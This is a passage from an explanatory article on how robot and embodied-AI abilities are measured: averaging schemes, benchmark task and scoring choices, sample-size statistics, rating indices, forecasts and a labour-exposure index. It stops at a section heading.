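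GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, because one of its scores is zero and any product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny number, here a millionth of full marks, to keep the formula working. A thousandth would have given 31%, and a billionth 8%. The area score is less sensitive to this choice. With a true zero, it would be about 22% instead of 24%.

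However, the area score is very sensitive to small improvements from zero. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 1%, its ordinary average would barely change, but its area score would jump from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also simulates a model whose storage reaches 30% with everything else unchanged, which adds 3 points to the ordinary average and about 31 to the area score. A grader who awarded a few points for keeping notes could therefore more than double a model's apparent progress toward AGI.

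Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% partly because it is closer to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are in different units, and GPT-5 might have scored 58% on an easier benchmark.

His better argument is that a general system shouldn't have any crippling weakness. Printing the lowest score next to the average would show such a weakness more simply. For GPT-5 that would be "57%, lowest ability 0%", which readers can understand without knowing calculus.

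### Choosing the weights

Unequal weights can change a total as much as switching to a different kind of average can. If cloth-folding counts for 40% of the household robot's score and the other abilities for 15% each, its arithmetic mean falls from 0.60 to 0.46. If recognising objects gets the 40% instead, the mean rises to 0.69. A laundry might reasonably choose the first set of weights and a security company the second, even for the same robot. Others might base their weights on the hours people spend on each kind of work.

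*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a weighted geometric mean of ten components, including planning, memory and economic output. Eight components have a weight of 1, self-revision has 1.5 and embodiment has 0.5, or 5% of the total weight. Embodiment is optional at every level of the scale, including "Full AGI", and has no weight for software-only systems.

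The embodiment score is itself a geometric mean of a robot's success rate, its safety, and how closely its success rates in simulation and reality agree. Multiplying them prevents a dangerous robot from earning a high score just for completing tasks. But it also rewards a robot that rarely succeeds, if it is safe and does equally badly in simulation and reality. A robot that has no accidents and succeeds in 10% of attempts in both settings gets 0.46 before Chojecki rescales the result against reference values.

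His index also gives developers an odd incentive to leave a poor robot body out of the assessment. A system with perfect scores in the other nine parts would have an index of 0.86 if it scored 0.05 for embodiment, and zero if it scored zero. If its developer classified it as software and left the body out, its index would be 1.

Some weights have little to do with ability. *Robot Rankings* (2026), a weekly table on the website Androids.com, scores 13 humanoid-robot companies from 0 to 10 on five criteria.

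| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Deployment | 30% |
| Capability | 25% |
| Funding | 20% |
| Manufacturing | 15% |
| Momentum | 10% |

Funding and momentum together make up 30% of the score, more than capability does. Suppose two companies are equal in deployment and manufacturing. The first has an excellent robot but little money or publicity, so it gets 9 for capability and 3 each for funding and momentum. The second gets 3 for capability and 9 each for funding and momentum. The second company finishes 3 points ahead out of 100, even though its robot is worse.

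That might suit an investor who wants to know which companies will survive. The site publishes its weights, marks down staged and remote-controlled demonstrations, and describes its scores as "informed editorial opinion, not audited fact". But a company can rise in this table by raising money, without its robot learning to do anything new.

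## Running robot trials and counting successes

Any average of a robot's abilities depends on success rates, which can rise or fall with the tester's choice of setting, robot, tasks, amount of practice, definition of success and number of episodes. AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which Artificial Analysis published on 25 November 2026, is a good main example because its rules are short and other benchmarks differ from it on almost every choice.

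### Simulation or hardware

NVIDIA describes real-world robot testing as expensive, slow and difficult to reproduce. The robotics company XDOF, for example, runs each of the 16 tasks in its Ember-0 benchmark 30 times on physical two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report, six workstations running in parallel can finish those 480 episodes in a day. People also label the steps, failed grasps and collisions.

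In simulation, a tester can run many copies of a scene at once, give every model the same scenes, and use software to measure exactly how much water went into a pot. RoboColiseum, a simulation platform with 78 tasks, compared four language models in October 2026. According to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), it used the same samples and fixed random seeds for all of them, so no model got an easier layout by luck.

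The main disadvantage of simulation is the sim-to-real gap. Simulators also limit which tasks a tester can include. NVIDIA's simulated benchmark RoboLab has only rigid objects on a table, and *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't fully capture the difficulty of handling cloth, cables or bags. XDOF's tests on physical robots include unfolding a T-shirt. Models failed all 143 valid attempts before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in November.

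Artificial Analysis runs both physical and simulated tests. In October 2026 it released AA-Robotics, in which language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. The simulated test followed a month later and used a humanoid instead of arms, since a humanoid can fall in simulation without causing damage.

### The robot and its controls

The simulated humanoid is a Unitree G1, and it has to walk, look around and use both hands at once. The scores apply only to that robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a wider range of robots, including a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a physical four-legged robot. Embodied First Exam, a much larger collection of simulated tests, covers 44 robots.

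The choice of robot body can affect whether a model succeeds. In RoboColiseum's simulations, GPT-6 Astra could pick up and place objects with simple grippers. When researchers gave it hands with 20 finger joints each and asked it to stack bowls, it never got a stable grip, even after they supplied the positions and shapes of the fingers and palm.

RoboColiseum's ranking compares complete systems that ran under different conditions. The platform connected its four language models to the robot through one shared harness, but Gemini 4 Argon ran at a medium reasoning setting and the others at high, because Argon was too slow at high for a large batch of tests. The platform also ranks dedicated robot policies, which kept their own training and control methods.

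### Choosing the tasks

AA-Robotics-Sim has ten tasks in four groups.

| Group | Task | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied reasoning | Toy piano | The last key presses match the melody |
| | Chess | The board shows Black's checkmate, and the hand is open |
| | Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Pick and place | Box to shelf | The box rests on the target shelf, with the hands away |
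| | Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away |
| | Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
| Assembly and tool use | Conveyor | The part is fully seated on the cart, and the hand is open |
| | Pour-over | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| | Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Mobility | Navigation | The robot walks to the goal without moving a package |

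The results varied widely by task. Every model reached the goal in every navigation episode, and most played the full melody in most of their piano episodes, but no model got any laundry into the drum. Replacing the laundry task with another walking task would have raised every model's score without any change to the models.

RoboColiseum's total scores also depend on the mix of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 overall, the highest of the four language models and just below the 77.54 scored by Paimon, a dedicated robot policy. But on general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring, the language models scored between 39 and 47 and the dedicated policies between 63 and 66. The language models offset most of that difference with their scores on following instructions and understanding space.

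RoboLab gives each of its 120 tasks a difficulty score, which is the number of steps plus a weight for the hardest skill. The weight runs from 0 for recognising an object to 3 for turning one over. A three-step task that includes setting a mug upright would score 6, and a score of 5 or more counts as complex.

The wording of an instruction can change the result. The best policy in the RoboLab paper, a VLA called π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of episodes with the standard instructions but only 15.3% with vaguer ones. In one example from Yang and colleagues, π0.5 finished in 8.9 seconds when told "Take all the bananas out of the bin" but never finished when told "Empty the grey bin" in the same scene.

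### How much practice to allow

Before the scored episodes, each model in AA-Robotics-Sim gets five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene. It can keep only the files it writes, such as notes and code. Each of the ten scored episodes then starts in another new scene with a fresh copy of those files. Details of the task also change, so the model can't just replay the melody or chess move it practised.

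The score therefore depends partly on how well a model learns from a few attempts and writes down what it learned. This fits Chollet's idea of intelligence better than a test of existing skill would. It also makes comparisons with VLAs awkward, because a VLA may have learned the same chore from hundreds of human demonstrations.

RoboLab does not allow policies to train in its simulator. The policies it tested were trained only on recordings of a physical robot arm, so the simulated scenes were new to them. Yang and colleagues contrast this with LIBERO, a popular benchmark that often uses nearly identical environments for training and testing.

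Hints are another kind of preparation. In one of RoboColiseum's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra recognised a cooking pot but approached it at an awkward angle. After researchers told it how to grasp the pot, it lined up its grippers with the handles and lifted the pot steadily. The researchers left this run out of the ranking, which allows no task-specific advice. If one developer could add such advice and another could not, the ranking would partly measure how well the developers understood the tasks.

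### What counts as success

Most pass conditions describe only how an episode ends. In the piano task, a robot can make any number of false starts and still pass if the final notes are right. One RoboLab policy put an orange in a bin that it was supposed to leave alone, and still passed. RoboLab therefore also records wrong grasps, dropped objects and collisions. These records may be more useful than the success rate to someone deciding whether to let a robot near fragile objects.

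On Artificial Analysis's partial-credit scale, a full success earns 100 points and an incomplete attempt earns fewer. A model's score is its mean across all episodes. The published figures imply that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 7,100 points over 100 episodes, with 6,100 from its 61 successes and 1,000 from its 39 failures, or about 26 points per failure.

| Model | Full successes in 100 episodes | Score | Average points per failure |
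|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 | 22 |

Partial credit narrows Astra's lead over Fable from 18 points to 13.5, because Fable had more failures that could earn points. Fable would have ranked ahead of Astra if its failures had earned an average of 50 points each, for instance because it tended to fail near the end of a task.

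On RoboLab's moderately difficult tasks, two models ranked differently by success rate than by average score. PaliGemma, a vision-language model that researchers had adapted for robots, succeeded in 4.9% of episodes and had an average score of 0.16 out of 1. A VLA called π0 succeeded in only 3.6% but averaged 0.18. Chance may explain the difference in success rates, which amounts to about five episodes out of roughly 380 per model.

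The scoring method has a clearer effect on how difficult tasks appear. π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of episodes on simple tasks and 13.5% on complex ones, but its average partial-credit score was slightly higher on the complex tasks (0.44) than on the simple ones (0.39). A longer task has more milestones, so a robot can earn credit for several before it fails.

Partial credit is most useful when robots rarely succeed, since it can distinguish a robot that nearly finishes a task from one that moves its arm without making progress. Whether a partly finished chore is useful to a customer depends on the chore. A robot that loads four of five shirts into a washing machine has done most of the job, but one that drops a box just short of the shelf has done nothing useful.

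### How many episodes to run

Suppose a robot succeeds in six episodes out of ten. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over a very large number of similar episodes, could be well above or below 60%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

- $\hat p$ is the observed success rate.
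- $n$ is the number of episodes.
- $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many testers repeated the experiment and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 61 of 100 | 51% to 70% |
| 610 of 1,000 | 58% to 64% |

Ten episodes can show that a robot's success rate is neither very low nor very high, but little more. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on the abacus is compatible with a true success rate of 75%. Halving the width of the interval around an estimated success rate takes roughly four times as many episodes.

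Astra's lead in AA-Robotics-Sim is probably not due to luck, at least on these ten tasks. If episodes are independent, the 95% interval for its lead over Fable in full successes is about 4 to 32 percentage points. Fable's two extra successes over GPT-6.2 Sol are too few to show that it is better, because the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way.

Small gaps at the top of a ranking deserve even less attention. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported Claude Opus 5.5's 0.29-point win over GPT-6 Astra as an upset. If the totals were plain success rates from independent episodes, reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 340,000 episodes per model. Using identical scenes for both models reduces the number, but probably still leaves more episodes than a tester could run.

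Readers can calculate intervals themselves if testers publish counts as well as percentages. NVIDIA does this on RoboLab's leaderboard, where one entry is 1 success in 220 episodes. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that RoboArena, which ranks models on physical robots, now marks models with few trials.

### Episodes that share a task

The 51% to 70% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra assumes that its 100 episodes were independent, but they came in ten groups of ten. After Astra failed at the laundry nine times, the tenth failure added very little information about how it would do at other jobs.

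Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of episodes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of episodes per task, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a task are. It is 0 if knowing the task doesn't help predict the result, and 1 if every episode of a task has the same result. Astra's three perfect tasks and its complete failure at the laundry imply that $\rho$ was at least about 0.33. Its 100 episodes therefore gave no more information than about 25 independent ones would, and the margin of error is at least about 20 points either way.

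This wider margin applies to anyone who treats the ten tasks as a sample of household and light industrial work. Someone who only wants to know how Astra would do on the same ten tasks doesn't need it, because the differences between tasks would be the same next time. But the ten episodes of each task also share one set of notes, so if a model wrote down a misunderstanding during practice, it could spoil all ten. A tester would have to repeat the practice as well as the scored episodes to find out how often that happens.

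For measuring general ability, adding tasks usually helps more than adding repetitions. With variation like Astra's, running 100 different tasks once each would cut the margin from about 20 points to about 10, for the same number of scored episodes. Large collections such as Embodied First Exam, which has 1,090 tasks from 31 simulation suites, offer this statistical advantage. However, somebody has to build all those tasks, and a single episode reveals very little about any one of them. At five practice episodes per task, 100 tasks would also require 500 practice episodes instead of 50.

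### When failures become rare

At a 2026 robotics workshop, Jason Ma of the company Dyna said that "evaluation is the bottleneck". Paxton (2026), who helped run the workshop, explains that getting a good signal takes a long time once models are doing fairly well.

The arithmetic supports this. Consider a robot that loads 20 dishes a day. At a 95% success rate, it fails about once a day, and at 99% about once every five days. Its owner would notice the improvement, but a tester would need many episodes to detect it. The number required for each version of the robot is approximately

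$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true success rates. The factor of 7.85 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. For 95% and 99%, the top of the fraction is 0.0475 + 0.0099 = 0.0574 and the bottom is 0.0016, which gives about 280 episodes for each version.

Each row below shows an improvement that eliminates four failures out of five.

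| Improvement | Episodes needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 17 |
| 75% to 95% | 47 |
| 95% to 99% | 280 |
| 99% to 99.8% | 1,460 |

On Ember-0, the average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. About 70 independent episodes per model would normally be enough to detect an improvement that large, and XDOF's standard run has 480. If two later models reached 95% and 99% on every task, comparing them task by task would take about 9,000 episodes, or 19 days at XDOF's rate. Telling 99% from 99.8% would take over three months, by which time both models might be out of date.

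Even a perfect record is weak evidence of reliability unless it covers many attempts. A robot must complete 299 independent attempts without a failure before a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 99%.

Testers can save time by making failures more common. In RoboColiseum's instruction-following tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 96, so thousands of ordinary episodes might not be enough to tell them apart. When the testers dropped camera frames, blocked part of the lens and added noise, Sol fell to about 18 and Opus to about 76. If those scores are treated as success rates, ten episodes per model would normally be enough.

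RoboLab uses a similar method to find out which changes lower a robot's success rate. On two simple tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in at least 90% of episodes when the lighting was altered, but in only 60% when the testers moved the camera on the robot's wrist. Such tests locate weaknesses with little effort, but they don't measure how often the robot will fail in an ordinary kitchen, because that also depends on how often somebody knocks the camera.

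### Reporting time and cost

A success rate counts a dish loaded in an hour the same as one loaded in ten seconds. Artificial Analysis reports time and cost separately from the score, so a slow or expensive model can still come first. RoboColiseum's testers also estimated what each of the four language models cost to run. GPT-6.1 Sol came third on total score, but its low estimated cost could make it the best choice for a developer with a limited budget.

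Recording how long runs take can also reveal differences that success rates miss when there are few episodes. RoboColiseum tested GPT-6 Astra on ten tasks with and without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target. Without the feedback, the model's success rate fell from 90% to 80%, a difference of one task that could easily be luck. But the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and 新智元 reports that the average run lengthened from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. These increases are much better evidence that the feedback helped.

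Average run time can be misleading because a robot that gives up quickly looks fast. When the testers removed Astra's depth information, its success rate fell to 80% and it issued a third more movement steps, yet its average run got shorter. Testers should therefore report times for successes and failures separately. They should also state whether the simulation pauses while the model thinks, because a real environment keeps changing during that time, as when water is pouring from a kettle.

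A simple alternative is to publish the share of episodes that succeed within several time limits, such as one minute, ten minutes and an hour. A robot that finishes 5%, 40% and 90% of its jobs within those limits might be fine for tidying up overnight but too slow to serve breakfast.

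## Pooling many benchmarks into one index

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61% of its episodes on AA-Robotics-Sim, and π0.5 succeeded in 28% on RoboLab. We can't tell from these figures how much better Astra is, because the robots, tasks and rules were different. Developers also rarely run every policy on every benchmark, so a table of all the published results would have many gaps. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index rates each policy by its odds of outscoring other policies on the same benchmark, which avoids comparing scores across benchmarks.

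### How the ratings work

Ratings of this kind are best known from chess. They assume that each policy $i$ has a single strength, $s_i$, and that its odds of outscoring policy $j$ are the ratio of their strengths:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{s_i}{s_j}$$

A policy four times as strong as its rival therefore has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. Strengths can differ enormously, so ratings use their logarithms:

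$$R_i = 400\log_{10} s_i + c$$

The constant $c$ moves every rating up or down together. It disappears when one rating is subtracted from another, which leaves $R_i - R_j = 400\log_{10}(s_i/s_j)$. Rearranging that gives the rule for reading Playground's index:

$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_i - R_j)/400}$$

For the odds to double, the lead must grow by $400 \log_{10} 2$, which is about 120 points.

| Rating lead | Odds of outscoring the rival | Chance |
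|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Ratings can also compare policies that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose the odds that policy A beats B are 4 to 1 on one benchmark, and the odds that B beats C are 5 to 1 on another. Multiplying them gives odds of 20 to 1 that A beats C. In rating points, A leads B by 241 and B leads C by 280, so A leads C by about 520. With hundreds of results, software usually searches for the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Ratings can still be calculated when some results are missing, but they then depend more on the assumption that strength is a single quantity.

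That assumption is sometimes wrong. On RoboColiseum, the dedicated policy Paimon beat all four language models at general manipulation but lost to them at following instructions, so one rating per system could not describe both results. Still, some robot benchmarks produce similar rankings of policies. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a network of evaluators who choose their own scenes and tasks and compare two policies at a time on physical robots, without knowing which is which. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab, although simulated, produces rankings similar to RoboArena's.

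When benchmarks disagree, choosing which to include in an index affects the ranking much as weighting them does. Language models held first and second place on Playground on 23 November 2026. About a week later, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a dedicated robot model from Manifold AI led the main ranking of RoboDojo-Sim, ahead of OpenAI's entry. An index made only of benchmarks like RoboDojo-Sim might therefore have a different leader.

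### Averages, shared questions and cautious ratings

A weighted average is easier to understand than a rating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index for language models that combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. A model without a score on one of the nine has no total unless someone supplies the missing score, which is manageable for a firm that runs the tests itself. Supplying missing scores would be much harder for an index of robots, since a benchmark might require a particular robot arm in a particular laboratory.

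Averages also change when the organization that maintains an index changes its component benchmarks. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered version 4 of this index in fourth place in October 2026. It lost that place the following week, when Artificial Analysis updated the index.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence pools benchmarks' questions instead of their results. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that the academy tested 30 models on 14 abilities using 13,262 questions selected from 27 public benchmarks. This largely solves the problem of missing results, but it only works for testing reasoning about physical tasks, because robots are much harder to move between laboratories than questions are. The academy publishes separate rankings for manipulation in simulation and on physical robots.

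Any index also has to deal with models that have few results. Playground's charts use hollow points for models with a rating from only one robot benchmark, such as GPT-6.2 Sol. LLM Stats, a site that ranks AI models, builds the uncertainty into the score. It estimates a model's skill, $\mu$, and the standard deviation of that estimate, $\sigma$, and publishes only

$$r = \mu - 3\sigma$$

A new model with an estimate of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 100 would score 1,700. An older model with an estimate of 1,900 and a standard deviation of 30 would score 1,810 and rank higher. This prevents a lucky first result from putting a model at the top, but it also lets a model's score rise just because somebody has tested it more.

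### The jump in autumn 2026

The best policy in Playground's index in October 2024 was π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, rated about 1250. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 2051. The difference of about 800 points implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 in Astra's favor.

Most of the recent rise came after August 2026. In the year to that month, the leader's rating rose about 150 points, which multiplied its odds against π0 by 2.4. In the next three months it rose about 380 points, which multiplied the odds by more than nine. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 of those 380 points within eight days in November, multiplying the odds by five. Dedicated robot models also improved, but at the slower pace of the previous two years.

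Playground estimates that the leader's odds doubled about every five months over the two years, and about every five weeks from the start of September. Nine of the ten highest-ranked policies in late November were less than three months old. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months after a year without measurable progress.

Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in the next three months. This rise supports the claim that progress accelerated, and it doesn't depend on the rating formula. The best policy still fell short of 80% on more than half of the tasks.

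### Why 100 to 1 is less impressive than it sounds

π0 is easy to beat. On the three sets of RoboLab episodes that NVIDIA lists, it succeeded in 27 of 420, 16 of 840 and 1 of 220. GR00T N1.6, another robot model, outscored it on all three while succeeding in only 10%, 5% and 3%. A policy can therefore beat π0 consistently and still fail nearly every time.

Odds can also become very large even when the difference in ability is modest. Suppose one robot completes 1% of its tasks and another completes 10%. If each attempts 100 independent episodes, the second robot's odds of finishing with the higher score are about 1,000 to 1, counting a tie as half a win. With only 20 episodes each, the odds fall to about 9 to 1 because luck has more effect on a shorter test. Real indices usually produce less extreme odds because a policy that is better overall can still do worse on a particular benchmark.

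The index has no human rating either, so it can't be used to measure how far robots are from human ability. To add one, Playground would need people to do the same tasks, preferably by operating the same robots, and many would probably complete nearly all of them. Such results are hard to turn into a rating, because if a person succeeded every time and every robot did worse, the data would set no upper limit on the person's rating.

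A model can also lead a benchmark while failing most of it. Manifold AI's model ranked first on RoboDojo-Sim with an average success rate of 36.05%.

### Robot skill and coding skill

Language models often control robots by writing code, so models that code better should usually control robots better. Playground compared the index ratings of 21 language models with their average percentile on 13 independent coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

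The newest leading models did much better with robots than their coding results would predict. Playground fitted a trend line to the 13 models released before October 2026 and measured how far later models were from it.

| Model | Points above the coding trend | Points above the trend for coding and general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 362 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (one robot benchmark) | 237 | 198 |
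| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 186 |

A surplus of 382 points means Astra's odds of beating any given rival are nine times what we would expect from its coding skill. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose by 20 but the robot rating by only 70.

Playground checked whether one unusual coding benchmark could explain the result. Astra was about 400 to 550 points above the trend on every coding benchmark that listed it, whereas the earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of it. Astra and Fable also stayed above the trend for coding and general intelligence every time Playground resampled the earlier models. Some surplus is expected among the leading models because they lead partly through good luck on robot tests, but luck is unlikely to explain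 a surplus this large.

Playground believes that AI companies are now tuning their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't yet establish the cause. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its core research team. That fits Playground's theory, but the report appeared three days before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so it reveals little about how OpenAI trained that model.

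Better spatial reasoning is at least as plausible. Williams notes that OpenAI's launch videos for GPT-6 Astra showed it making 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and that this prompted people to try it with robots. A model that has learned to place parts accurately in design software might also place a gripper accurately, even if nobody trained it on robots. Playground's adjustment for general intelligence doesn't rule this out, because it uses Artificial Analysis' index, which is mainly text-based, with image tests in a separate suite. A large improvement in vision could therefore raise a model's robot rating while hardly changing its coding or general scores.

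Some of the surplus may come from the harness. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, describes tests with a physical two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two tests when it used camera images to direct the movements itself. It succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test when it had to use text descriptions to choose from a list of ready-made movements. If benchmark teams learned during the autumn to give language models more direct control, models released in November would have benefited more than those tested earlier.

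The harness effect can also be much smaller. According to 数码选购课, an NVIDIA study called Astranomy ran GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks in two ways. The model succeeded in 74.8% of episodes as an agent that could work through a problem at length, and in 66.3% when given simple, separate requests. The odds of success differ by a factor of only 1.5, far less than the ninefold surplus in Astra's rating.

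The trend line may exaggerate the surplus. Percentiles leave little room near the top, so the best models can become much better programmers while gaining only a few percentile points. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for the game Earthborne Rangers, plotting each model's result against the score that its general capability index predicts. In both cases, a model far above the line has some advantage that the predictor doesn't capture, but the chart doesn't show what it is. Testing old and new models with the same harness, on both robot tasks and spatial puzzles without robots, would help explain the advantage. If the newest models were equally far ahead on the puzzles, robot-specific tuning would be a less convincing explanation.

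### Will robots finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks?

Playground applies its trends to the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses physical robots. If the pace since September continues for a year, it projects that the leading model will go from fully finishing about one in ten of these tasks to about nine in ten. Each finished task would then take about 3 minutes instead of 30 and cost about $12 in model fees instead of $115. At the slower two-year pace, the leader would finish about a quarter of the tasks, around 2.5 times faster and more cheaply than now.

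The projected savings come entirely from fewer failures. At a success rate of one in ten, $115 and 30 minutes per completed task equal about $11.50 and 3 minutes per attempt. Dividing those by a success rate of 0.9 gives results close to Playground's figures, so the projection doesn't assume that the models will become faster or cheaper.

This may overstate the cost. In NVIDIA's study, the simpler way of using GPT-6 Astra reduced the cost per success from $36.40 to $1.96 but lowered the success rate by 8.5 percentage points. Developers could make a similar tradeoff on other benchmarks, though success rates might fall more on the hardest tasks.

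The projected success rate is much less certain, because it depends on where the trend starts. Doubling every five months for a year multiplies the odds by about 5, while doubling every five weeks multiplies them by about 1,350. Playground's two forecasts imply a rough conversion from growth in the index, $g$, to the share of the hardest tasks finished, $p$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{9}\, g^{0.63}$$

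The fraction 1/9 is the current odds of success, or one finished task for every nine failures. The exponent of 0.63 reproduces both of Playground's forecasts. Applying it to other periods shows how much the results depend on the dates chosen.

| Period used for the trend | Time for the odds to double | Growth in a year | Hardest tasks finished after a year | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
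| August 2025 to August 2026 | 9.5 months | 2.4 times | 16% | $71 |
| Two years, Playground's fitted line | 5 months | 5 times | About 25% | $46 |
| October 2024 to November 2026, first and last ratings only | 3.7 months | 9 times | 31% | $37 |
| August 2025 to November 2026 | 3.4 months | 12 times | 34% | $34 |
| August 2026 to early November 2026 | 3 months | 15 times | 38% | $30 |
| Since 1 September 2026, Playground's fitted line | 5 weeks | 1,350 times | About 90% | $12 |

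Only the last row comes close to nine in ten. The row above it covers most of the same autumn but stops just before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Two releases in eight days therefore account for most of the difference between a robot that fails most of the hardest tasks and one that nearly always finishes them. A forecast based on the last row holds only if jumps like November's continue for a year, and it is based on less than three months of data.

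The fast pace could continue if companies have only recently started to train language models for robots, since they may have many easy improvements left to make. But if the November gains came from a one-off change, such as much better vision or more direct control, progress should slow again. The two-year trend is safer for planning, although a forecaster who relied on it in August would have badly underestimated the November results.

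Playground sells evaluations to robot developers, so the faster forecast suits it, but it also publishes the slower one. Readers can compare the two by late February 2027, when the leading rating should be about 2360 if the recent pace continues and about 2120 if progress follows the two-year pace.

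## Measuring by jobs done and what they cost

Playground's ratings compare robots only with one another. Human work provides an outside standard, because people already do the jobs and employers know how much they pay for the work. Anthropic's robot exposure index counts the job tasks that robots can do, Robots' Last Exam counts whole jobs finished to an acceptable standard, and the robot maker AgiBot wants to count hours of useful labour.

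### How Anthropic arrives at three-quarters

Anthropic's index, published in September 2026, covers about 19,000 tasks from about 900 US occupations (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, in Korean). Researchers who study automation often rate tasks instead of whole jobs. In an example from Anthropic's research on the labour market, a language model can grade homework but can't manage a classroom, so only part of a teacher's job is exposed to AI. "Exposed" means only that a machine can do the task.

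Anthropic's model Claude rated each physical task from E0 to E3, according to the settings in which existing robots can do it.

| Rating | Where robots can do the task | Share of all working hours | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere | 12% | 26% |
| E1 | Only in places designed for robots, such as an assembly line | 23% | 50% |
| E2 | Also in fairly orderly places, such as a warehouse | 10% | 22% |
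| E3 | Also in unpredictable places, such as a street | 1% | 2% |

The percentages are weighted by how long workers spend on each task and how many people have the job, so moving boxes in a warehouse counts for more than a rare repair. Physical work takes up 46% of all working hours. Robots can do the work in the bottom three rows, which takes up 34% of all working hours. That is 74% of physical work (34 ÷ 46), the headline figure.

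Two-thirds of that work is in the E1 row, where an employer must first design the workplace around the robot. A robot that has to work in strangers' kitchens can't rely on that. The E3 row is the most relevant to embodied AGI, but it contains only 2% of physical work. Some of that is presumably driving, and a driverless taxi can't do other physical tasks such as washing dishes.

The index also pools the abilities of every kind of robot. Anthropic defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, which includes driverless cars and warehouse carts as well as humanoids. The exposed share could therefore reach 100% through thousands of specialised machines, none of which could do another's job. This would be a hardware version of the "switch statement" Adams and his co-authors warned about. A rise in the index is good evidence that automation is spreading to new tasks, but weak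 evidence that any one robot is becoming more general.

The index has risen slowly. Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. If that rate held steady for the past 50 years, robots in the mid-1970s could do a little under 30% of today's mix of physical work. At the same rate, it would take another 34 years to halve the 26% that robots still can't do. Playground's leading rating rises much faster because a robot can raise it by doing familiar tasks more reliably, whereas the exposed share rises only when a robot does something no robot could do before.

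Nursing and general repair have low exposure even in highly controlled environments. These jobs may be a better guide than warehouse work to what general-purpose robots still lack, since redesigning the building wouldn't be enough for robots to do them.

### Claude as the rater

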